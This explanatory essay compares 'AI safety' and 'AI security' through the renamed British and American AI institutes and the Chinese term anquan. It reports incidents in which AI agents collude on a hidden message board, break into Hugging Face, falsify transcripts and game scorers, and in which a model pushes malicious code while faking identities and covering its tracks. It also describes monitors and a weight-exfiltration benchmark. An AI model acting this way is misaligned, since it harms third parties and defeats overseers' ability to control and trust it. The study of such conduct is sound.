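# From "AI safety" to "AI security": the renamed British and American institutes and the Chinese concept of anquan

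## Safety, security and misalignment: what the English words separate

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so the renamings raised the question of whether Western governments had moved towards the way Chinese policymakers already talk about AI. Such a shift might make it easier or harder for Chinese and Western researchers to work together on the problem of AI systems that pursue aims their makers never intended.

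A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and advises the state on their risks. Britain announced its institute in November 2023 with the stated mission of evaluating the risks of frontier models, the most capable models of the day. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, such as whether it can write code that breaks into a bank, or of its tendencies, such as whether it would break into one without being asked. An institute with limited staff has to decide how much of each to test, and its name is one clue to that decision, though not a very reliable one.

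### The two engineering words

English-speaking engineers distinguished safety from security long before chatbots existed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe safety as concerning the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security as concerning the harm its surroundings do to the system. They presented the paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, at the British institute's conference three months before the renaming. Zhao (2026) repeats their distinction in *此安全非彼安全*, which proposes a separate Chinese word for security.

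Zhao warns that the formula is not a complete definition. It leaves out the hostile actor, so taken literally it would make a flooded server room a security breach. If a train's brakes fail because a part has worn out, that is a safety matter. Someone who disables the brakes by breaking into the train's control network commits a security breach, which then causes a safety accident.

Engineering standards are more exact. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, a thing is safe when it carries no intolerable risk, and risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A safe system may therefore still hurt people occasionally. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, stresses that under the guide, society's current values determine what counts as tolerable. For security, the nearest equivalent that Zhao cites is ISO/IEC 27000, which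 covers only information. Under it, an organisation should keep information confidential, intact and available.

Safety and security engineers also work differently. Safety engineers list hazards, estimate failure rates and use evidence to argue that the remaining risk is low enough. Security engineers list the things worth protecting and the people who might want them, then map the routes an attacker could take and try some of them.

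In AI policy, safety is freedom from unacceptable harm that a system causes, whether or not anyone intends it. Security is protection of people, systems or states against someone who intends harm. The definitions overlap because a system can cause harm that somebody intends.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, try to remove the overlap by sorting risks by intent alone. They define AI safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A security problem requires an asset, an adversary who wants access to it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

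Their example comes from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line may garble, so she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the number from what he receives, and if the two differ, something went wrong on the way. This works against noise but not against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code computed from both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

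Lin and colleagues use these definitions to draw up two research agendas. The safety agenda covers alignment with human values, robustness to unfamiliar but benign conditions, interpretability (working out why a model produced what it did), bias, shutdown mechanisms, and long-term risks such as systems that seek power. The security agenda covers resistance to adversarial inputs, protection against poisoned training data and stolen models, access control, and supply chains. They want the two fields to work together and point out that a failure in either can undermine the other. For example, when an attacker gets past a model's safeguards, a security failure becomes a safety failure.

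Separating safety from security by the direction of harm usually gives the same result as separating them by the presence of intent. The results differ more for AI than they did for trains, because people can talk an AI model into doing harm and the model can also pursue a goal by itself.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse means a person using an AI system to do harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing letters to pensioners. Judged by the direction of harm, this is a safety problem, because the damage flows from the system into the world. Lin and colleagues divide misuse between safety and security. They count it under safety when a user relies on wrong medical advice that a model gave because of gaps in its training data, and under security when an attacker feeds a model text crafted to make it ignore its safeguards.

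The fraudster doesn't fit neatly under either safety or security. The intent is plainly criminal, which points to security. But Lin and colleagues' formal definition of security covers only attacks on the system, and if the chatbot had no safeguard against writing such letters, the fraudster didn't attack it. English vocabulary is part of the trouble, because Chinese makes a distinction here that the English word "misuse" does not. Zhao's Chinese table of the two fields puts foreseeable *wuyong* (误用, using a thing wrongly) under safety and *lanyong* (滥用, abusing it) under security, while the English version of the table has "misuse" in both places.

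A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Lin and colleagues place misalignment under safety, alongside software bugs and faulty specifications, because no human intends harm. Two other works disagree, each for a different reason.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment is not a part of safety. Alignment means that a system meets its makers' intent, whereas safety depends on whether it harms anyone, and the intent itself may be harmful. One of the paper's examples of an ordinary system requirement is that a self-driving car should get into the correct lane before a turn. A car can meet that requirement and still hit a cyclist on the way. This is a fair correction to anyone who treats "aligned" and "safe" as synonyms. But it changes little in practice, since a system that pursues unintended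 aims may still hurt people, and safety engineers then have to care.

Singhal, by contrast, argues that much of what developers call AI safety is security. In computing, a security policy divides the states of a system into authorised and unauthorised ones, and any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach. A model that deceives its developer or disables its monitoring has entered a state its owner did not authorise, so rules against such conduct are security rules, even if they are called safety rules. Singhal cites the British renaming as a case of a government making the shift from safety to security explicit.

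Singhal complains that developers can show that a model stays inside their own boundary without ever showing that the risk to society is tolerable. The argument's weakness is its broad definition of security, which doesn't require an attacker and so counts any forbidden outcome as a breach, including many accidents.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, but published definitions differ over how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The report's fuller wording, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts for emergency planning, requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose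 models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the term more broadly as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names misalignment as one possible source. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concludes that the two definitions conflict. If people briefly fail to steer a system and then easily regain control, the episode can count as loss of control under the European definition but not under the international report's.

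The international report treats loss of control as a safety problem, listing it with unreliable answers under malfunctions and putting malicious use in a separate category. But a person could also cause loss of control deliberately, by telling a model to copy itself and keep running. Singhal notes that OpenAI's risk framework treats self-replication as a concern whether or not someone instructed the model to do it.

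Three ways of drawing the line are now on the table, and they sort the three dangers differently:

| | By direction of harm | By human intent | By breach of the owner's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Safety | Security, if the person means harm | Security |
| Misalignment | Safety | Safety | Security |
| Loss of control | Safety | Safety, unless a person set it off on purpose | Security |

The table puts misalignment under "safety" twice, but the word fits it poorly. Safety engineering developed around parts that fail without any strategy. A cracked brake pad behaves the same way in the workshop and on the track, so a failure rate measured in one place is evidence about the other. That assumption is becoming less reliable for AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observed that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes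 in evaluations. A model that does this is more like an adversary than random noise, and a test designed to catch random errors, as a checksum is, will miss what it does.

Security engineering does not fit misalignment well either. It distinguishes assets, adversaries and vulnerabilities, but a misaligned model is both the asset and the adversary. The nearest familiar case is the dishonest employee, whom Lin and colleagues list among possible adversaries, but an employer does not build the employee. Security engineers generally take the attacker's motives as given and work on defenses. A developer can try to find out how training produced the model's motives, and then train the model differently. Most alignment research consists of this kind of work, which has no obvious place in a threat model.

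### One break-in, two labels

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI was testing them at the time. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models independently of their developers. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

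The test gave each agent a piece of software with a known weakness and asked it to exploit that weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Some of the tasks had been made impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave each other messages in a shared piece of OpenAI's infrastructure, and began to cooperate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

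The agents were looking for information about the scoring. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They hoped Hugging Face's servers held clues to how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's score. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined anyway, partly because they thought the research would help the group and partly from a general inclination to help their peers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, reports that some agents refused.

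The incident can first be read as a safety failure. The word fits both the direction of the harm and the intent behind it, because a system harmed its surroundings, no human directed the harm, and the agents pursued aims that OpenAI had not set. A safety institute would want to know where the behaviour came from, and OpenAI's own review suggests what it might find. During a training run that fed into the main model, agents probed their surroundings for hidden files and grading code increasingly often, and training then reinforced the habit. Unauthorised messaging also rose, probably because agents overextended what they had learned in training that allowed them to cooperate. OpenAI also found that agents adopted goals from other agents without much suspicion and rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible.

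Such an institute would rerun the agents under altered conditions to see what changed. OpenAI did a little of this. When it gave the model the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. METR wants outsiders to do more of this testing. The technology news site The Decoder reported that METR also called on companies to investigate what "motives" drive such conduct and how training and deployment conditions produce them. METR's own six days of work did not cover the training question, which it and OpenAI had agreed to leave out.

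A safety engineer in the older sense would also consider more than the model. Singhal cites the engineer Nancy Leveson for the principle that safety is a property of a whole system, never of a single component, and here the system included OpenAI's staff. One internal team had seen message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what it meant.

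For Hugging Face, the same event was clearly a security breach, because somebody outside got in, used stolen credentials and ran code on its machines. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive called it a "security breach". Under Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, the event is a safety failure if the system being considered is OpenAI's agents, because they harmed their surroundings, and a security failure if it is Hugging Face, because its surroundings harmed it.

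An institute working under the security label could study the incident without knowing why the agents acted as they did. It would examine how they got out of their isolated environment, which unknown flaws they found, how quickly they moved and what would have stopped them. It would measure what the models can do because, as OpenAI itself warns, a criminal with a comparable model could do the same on purpose. It would also study detection. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning, had it been running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

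OpenAI had already treated the agents' behaviour as a security problem once. After the early July outage, its security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally wiped the agents' first message board. After testing resumed, the agents had a new board by July 8, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The repairs closed some security holes, but the agents still had every reason to look for more. Treating the problem as one of safety might not have prevented this, since the team that noticed the odd behaviour in May did not stop it either. Tighter isolation alone might have been enough. Still, the episode is a very clear case of a fix that treats a misaligned model as a security hole.

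Whether the break-in was also a loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents, at least for some days, which arguably meets the European definition. It does not meet the international report's definition, because Hugging Face cut the agents off and OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on July 19. The report had concluded in February 2026, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By August, OpenAI was calling the break-in a "warning shot" and saying that present capabilities make such incidents possible.

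The two kinds of study also depend on each other for evidence. METR's account of the agents' reasons rests on transcripts of their reasoning and actions. The agents had worked out how to falsify parts of those transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the machine ran another. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Every case it saw was a small trial, and in those it examined the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators, but METR could not rule out that it had missed larger cases.

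## What the British renaming changed

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, made national security and protection from crime "founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI. In it, Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had already been doing security work, which is roughly what the government went on to argue.

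### The announcement and the letter to Parliament

The government named four harms from the misuse of AI that the institute would concentrate on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and one of its first projects would be to study how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider intelligence community. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

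The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected the same day in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It noticed that every harm on the list had a clear perpetrator. The list left out systems that fail to do what their owners expect, although models had already deceived people strategically and resisted being shut down. The center imagined such models being used in water management, in electricity grids or on the battlefield. It argued that looking only at misuse is like worrying only about who the pilot of an aeroplane is and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

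The criticism was fair, judging by the press release. But ten days later, Kyle (2025) addressed risks from AI itself in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Citing the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them. He also wrote that his department would deal with bias, one of the excluded topics, through a separate programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and through its work on AI assurance (checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly).

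Kyle's letter gave the institute one new instruction, which was to lead the testing of models of any origin, both closed ones and open ones, which anyone can download. By 2026 the AI Security Institute was comparing open models, including China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the best closed ones. It found the two Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

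In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the day of the letter, Kyle (2025) said that the new name "better reflects" priorities the team had always had. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, had made the same point in the press release. By their account, the government gave the institute a more accurate name and did not change its work, apart from adding the criminal misuse team. Readers can check this account against the institute's founding paper.

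### Scope before and after

That paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the new body the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It also stated, "Both AI safety and security are in scope," which supports Kyle. Fifteen months before Munich, it had already committed the institute to drawing on the defence and national security community to assess risks.

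But the government changed what it meant by "security" between the 2023 paper and the 2025 renaming. The paper defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who would disrupt, damage or steal them. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is not attacking the chatbot in this sense, so research on such requests came under safety. Under these definitions, an "AI Security Institute" would have protected AI models from hackers. In 2025 the government used "security" to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI, so the research on weapons and hacking moved from safety to security without having to change.

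The table compares the 2023 evaluation plans with the priorities in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) and the institute's later list of research areas.

| Risk | Planned in November 2023 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, as a research domain of its own |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, under "dual-use science" |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | Cybercrime only | Yes, with a new team |
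| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No; left to the parent department |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes, under "human influence" |
| Wider effects on society | Yes | Yes, under "societal resilience" |
| Weak safeguards in models | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, with added research on alignment and control |

Bias is the only subject that the institute clearly dropped. The founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the areas the institute would probably evaluate, and it gave the analysis of training data for bias as an example of a tool the institute might build. This is hard to reconcile with Kyle's remark about what the team had "always" focused on, although the paper was a plan and the team may have done little about bias. Freedom of speech was not among the 2023 evaluation areas, so ruling it out did not change the institute's planned work.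 The Center for AI Policy linked the exclusions to politics, saying that some people had come to think of "AI safety" as including emotional harm, a highly partisan subject.

The main addition is work on crime, and the research agenda describes how the institute tests whether models will help criminals. Staff worked with other parts of government to write requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors, and reworded them many times to build a large set. They put the requests to a range of models and had another model grade each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that the tests covered only text and single exchanges. The tests also measured only whether a model complied, which is a weak guide to whether a real embezzler would get further with the model than with a search engine.

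Most of the work listed under "societal impacts" in 2023 survived the renaming, though some of it does not fit the word "security" well. The AI Security Institute has published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, and in April 2026 it published work on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy may do real harm, but no hostile actor is behind it. The agenda includes such subjects because the institute chooses risks that could either cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and the first criterion does not require a hostile actor.

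Kyle's "won't change" was mostly accurate about which risks the institute studies, but it poorly describes how much attention each one got afterwards. The largest growth on the public record is in a field the press release did not mention.

### Research and grants on misalignment

The founding paper already listed loss of control as its fourth area for testing. The government wanted the institute to test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves without help or adapt when people tried to intervene. These are mostly abilities, which a model may have without ever using.

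The 2025 agenda covers models' tendencies in more depth. Its "autonomous systems" team set out to study both whether models can get around the controls on them and whether they are inclined to, for instance by trying to escape human control permanently. One product was a benchmark of 50 tasks that test the smaller skills a model would need to replicate itself. In one task, the model has to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while finishing a legitimate job and without a second model detecting it.

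Although the institute now has "security" in its name, the team used older safety engineering methods from nuclear power and aviation to decide what to test. One is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

The day after the agenda came out, *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* set out the plans of the institute's alignment researchers. They work on AI systems that pursue a seriously harmful course of action by themselves, outside human control. They start from the premise that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They sketch a "safety case", a structured argument that a given system is safe, and look for the steps that nobody can yet support. They then try to restate each gap as a well-defined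 problem for an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, so that specialists can work on it without first becoming alignment researchers.

The institute also funds outside research. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on alignment and control (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*). Governments, companies, venture capitalists and philanthropists back the fund, so not all of the money is British public money. By comparison, the government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. The institute's Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, supports research into preventing misuse, according to techUK (2025), the trade association for Britain's technology industry.

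Applicants to the Alignment Project must address one of two questions, set out in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even when the systems try to. The second is how to design systems that do not try to take such actions. The first question fits a threat model, but the second is plainly alignment research, which the institute still funds even though it uses the word "security" in both questions.

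### The July 2026 test

The AI Security Institute's most detailed work on misalignment began by accident, during a test of misuse. In July 2026 it was measuring how well AI agents could hack, to learn what a criminal might do with them. The agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, called a cyber range. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, staff ran this test 122 times with seven models on two ranges. They gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see the models' full ability.

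On July 28 the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. An agent running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, had submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It had also created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no real-world harm from the incident. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert.

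The institute later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had given these agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything, unlike OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody had told them to leave third parties alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits, but the institute found the same conduct in runs where the agent had what it needed. Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

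After the incident, the institute responded as a security team would, by tightening network access, starting to build monitors that watch a test while it runs, and adding checks that tasks are solvable. It then investigated why the model had behaved this way, which the security label doesn't obviously call for. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduced the results on October 23 and defined alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given". The second half of that definition is close to Singhal's idea of a breach of the owner's policy, so under the institute's wording an alignment failure can also be a security failure.

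Mythos 5 might have made an honest mistake. During the test it had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if the institute had invented them for the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. An agent on a long task cannot keep everything in its context, so it periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers returned to the point before the model submitted the code and edited its summary, adding between one and sixteen pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the outside world's responses, or stopped to ask it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

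Mythos 5's answers changed with the evidence. After about four edits, it stated more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with all sixteen edits, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section expressly telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Mistaken belief is therefore not enough to explain the attacks.

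Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning" instead. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that an AI ran the project because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Random errors would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. A lack of ability doesn't explain the errors either, because Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Claude models did. The researchers think the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task, but they say this is hard to establish because much of their evidence is the model's own words.

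To see whether the July attack was a fluke, they also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four others did so in 8% or less, and two never did. The newer Claude models behaved far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also difficult to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

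This is the kind of study expected of a safety institute, but an institute with "security" in its name did it, published it and filed it under "Alignment". The Center for AI Policy had charged that the institute would watch only the pilot, and by October 2026 that prediction had proved wrong.

Part of the criticism still holds. The center worried about ordinary malfunctions as well as scheming models, and the research agenda doesn't clearly cover a model that runs a water plant badly because it lacks the skill, unless "societal resilience" includes that case. The institute also had no monitor for misaligned conduct in July. It had designed the test around what a human attacker could do with a model, so it learned of the model's own behavior from a network alarm.

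### Defence ties and dependence on companies

AI Now, an American research institute critical of the large technology companies, raised a different objection in February 2025. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She argued that such models are vulnerable to cyberattack and that adversaries could extract sensitive data from them, so using them in defence might weaken national security. She also feared that officials would examine the systems superficially "under the banner of security" and approve them before they were ready. She wanted the kind of evaluation that safety-critical industries use, insulated from partnerships with AI companies.

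The documents only modestly support her on the defence tie. The founding paper, issued under the old name, had already promised cooperation with the defence community. Kyle's letter describes the laboratory's role as helping to assess models' "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons, which is very different from approving a chatbot for battlefield use. But outsiders cannot check much of this work. The institute's agenda withholds its full methods and aims because they are sensitive, and it omits the details of the work on dual-use science altogether. That secrecy makes sense for research on pathogens, but it leaves the public relying on the government's description.

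The scrutiny in the Mythos 5 case was more than superficial. The institute worked closely with Anthropic, and a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts, but it still published results that embarrassed both. It also gave METR, the independent evaluator, access for an outside review. As for premature approval, the founding paper expressly denied the institute the role of declaring any system "safe" or deciding on its release.

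Khlaaf's point about insulation from industry has held up better. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and the economy. Companies also help to back the Alignment Project. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective but points out that it cannot legally compel a company to share a model. It depends on the goodwill of the firms it tests. This matters a good deal for misalignment, because an evaluator can measure a model's hacking skill from outside but needs the developer's records to explain why the model behaves as it does. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training which rewards finished tasks had produced Mythos 5's behaviour, but they could not settle the question because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained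 it.

The institute's dependence on voluntary access was already a weakness when it was called the AI Safety Institute, and the renaming did not change it. The founders expected access to be voluntary from the start, and the government never made the institute a regulator.

### The directors' letter

On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, to brief him on the growing risks of AI. Burnham had the letter published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Companies were already using AI to help make their next models, and the directors judged that full recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

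*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the directors' conclusion. They believed that, on present trends, AI may outpace people's ability to monitor and correct it, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". They added that present safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute's alignment team had written something similar eighteen months earlier, but now the directors were telling the prime minister.

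The institute also had findings relevant to misuse. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) summarises its research, which found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. These hacking skills are a security problem when a criminal directs them. After July the institute had reason to treat them as a safety problem too, because they had let Mythos 5 do things that nobody had asked for.

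Burnham took up the warning about control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) opens with the demand that humans "must always retain control over AI systems", and it commits him to putting "AI safety", under that name, at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The government's latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI. That money must also pay for AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so the figure doesn't show how much the institute will have to spend, or how much of that will go to work on misalignment.

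## What the American renamings changed

The United States renamed its institute twice, and neither new name contains "safety" or "security". In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by mid-October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain had put "security" into its institute's name and kept studying misalignment. The American government left "security" out of both names but wrote it into much of the center's mandate.

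The first American renaming nearly kept the word "safety." On May 29, 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration had chosen that name, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. Two days earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told an awards ceremony that people want somewhere to go to ask, "Is this a safe model?" ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* takes the remark from the entertainment news site Deadline. Lutnick added that the government would not regulate the models. He evidently did not object to the word "safe" that week, but by the following Tuesday the institute's name no longer included "safety."

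### Lutnick's statement, clause by clause

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on June 3, uses "safety" only in the institute's old name. Lutnick complains that "censorship and regulations" had come in "under the guise of national security", but he keeps national security as a goal, promising that commercial AI will stay "secure to our national security standards".

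The statement gives the center six tasks. The first, which uses "security" in the older engineering sense, is to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards.

Under the second task, the center signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for capabilities that may endanger national security. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable" seems meant to exclude dangers supported only by argument, which in mid-2025 included much of what people feared from loss of control. But "such as" leaves the list open, and after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, uninstructed hacking was no longer hypothetical. The word "capabilities" is a larger obstacle to work on misalignment, because the task doesn't mention what models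 tend to do, such as hacking without being asked.

The third task is to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI and assess the state of international competition. This is closer to an intelligence analyst's work than a safety engineer's, since a safety engineer's job doesn't involve judging which country has the better technology.

The fourth task comes closest to covering misalignment. The center must look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI, including "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is behavior that someone has planted in a model and that stays hidden until a particular signal triggers it. The fourth task would plainly apply to a Chinese coding assistant that quietly inserts a flaw into its user's software. If an American assistant learned to do the same by accident in training,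 the user would be no better off, but the center could address the behavior under the second task only by treating it as a dangerous capability.

The fifth task is coordination with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The sixth is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The center therefore tests American companies' models, argues their case against foreign regulators and serves as industry's main point of contact in the government. These roles can coexist, but a tester with a stake in the success of the companies it tests needs some safeguard against that conflict of interest, and Lutnick's statement includes none.

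### A new mission or an old one

Opinions differed on how much of this was new. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name", and credited support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from mitigating long-term risks and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

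The center worked on testing AI for national security risks both before and after the renaming. In November 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the center, lists the taskforce's first members. They included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The taskforce covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. One of its stated aims was to stop adversaries from misusing American innovation. It kept working after the renaming and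 had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

American officials, like British ones, had therefore been doing security work under a safety label. The goal of maintaining American leadership in AI also predated Lutnick's statement, as it appeared in the 2024 announcement. But that announcement paired national security with "public safety" throughout, and his statement leaves out the latter phrase. The taskforce's remit did not include the duties to search foreign models for political influence and to resist foreign regulation. MacKenzie was largely right about the dangerous-capability tests, and Carvao was largely right about the purposes the administration had now attached to them.

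Some of the center's later work fits the words "standards and innovation" reasonably well. NIST announced a research agreement between the center and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, and another with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, to support the evaluation of AI when agencies buy it. NIST has also published advice on the statistics of evaluations, urging evaluators to state the statistical model behind their analysis. This matters because a score of 60% on fifty hacking tasks can describe those fifty tasks or predict performance on hacking tasks in general, and the prediction is much less certain. An institute would need to know which of the two it was reporting, whether it worked on safety or security.

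### "Super intelligence"

Donald Trump signed the order behind the second renaming, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order directs every executive department and agency to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents.

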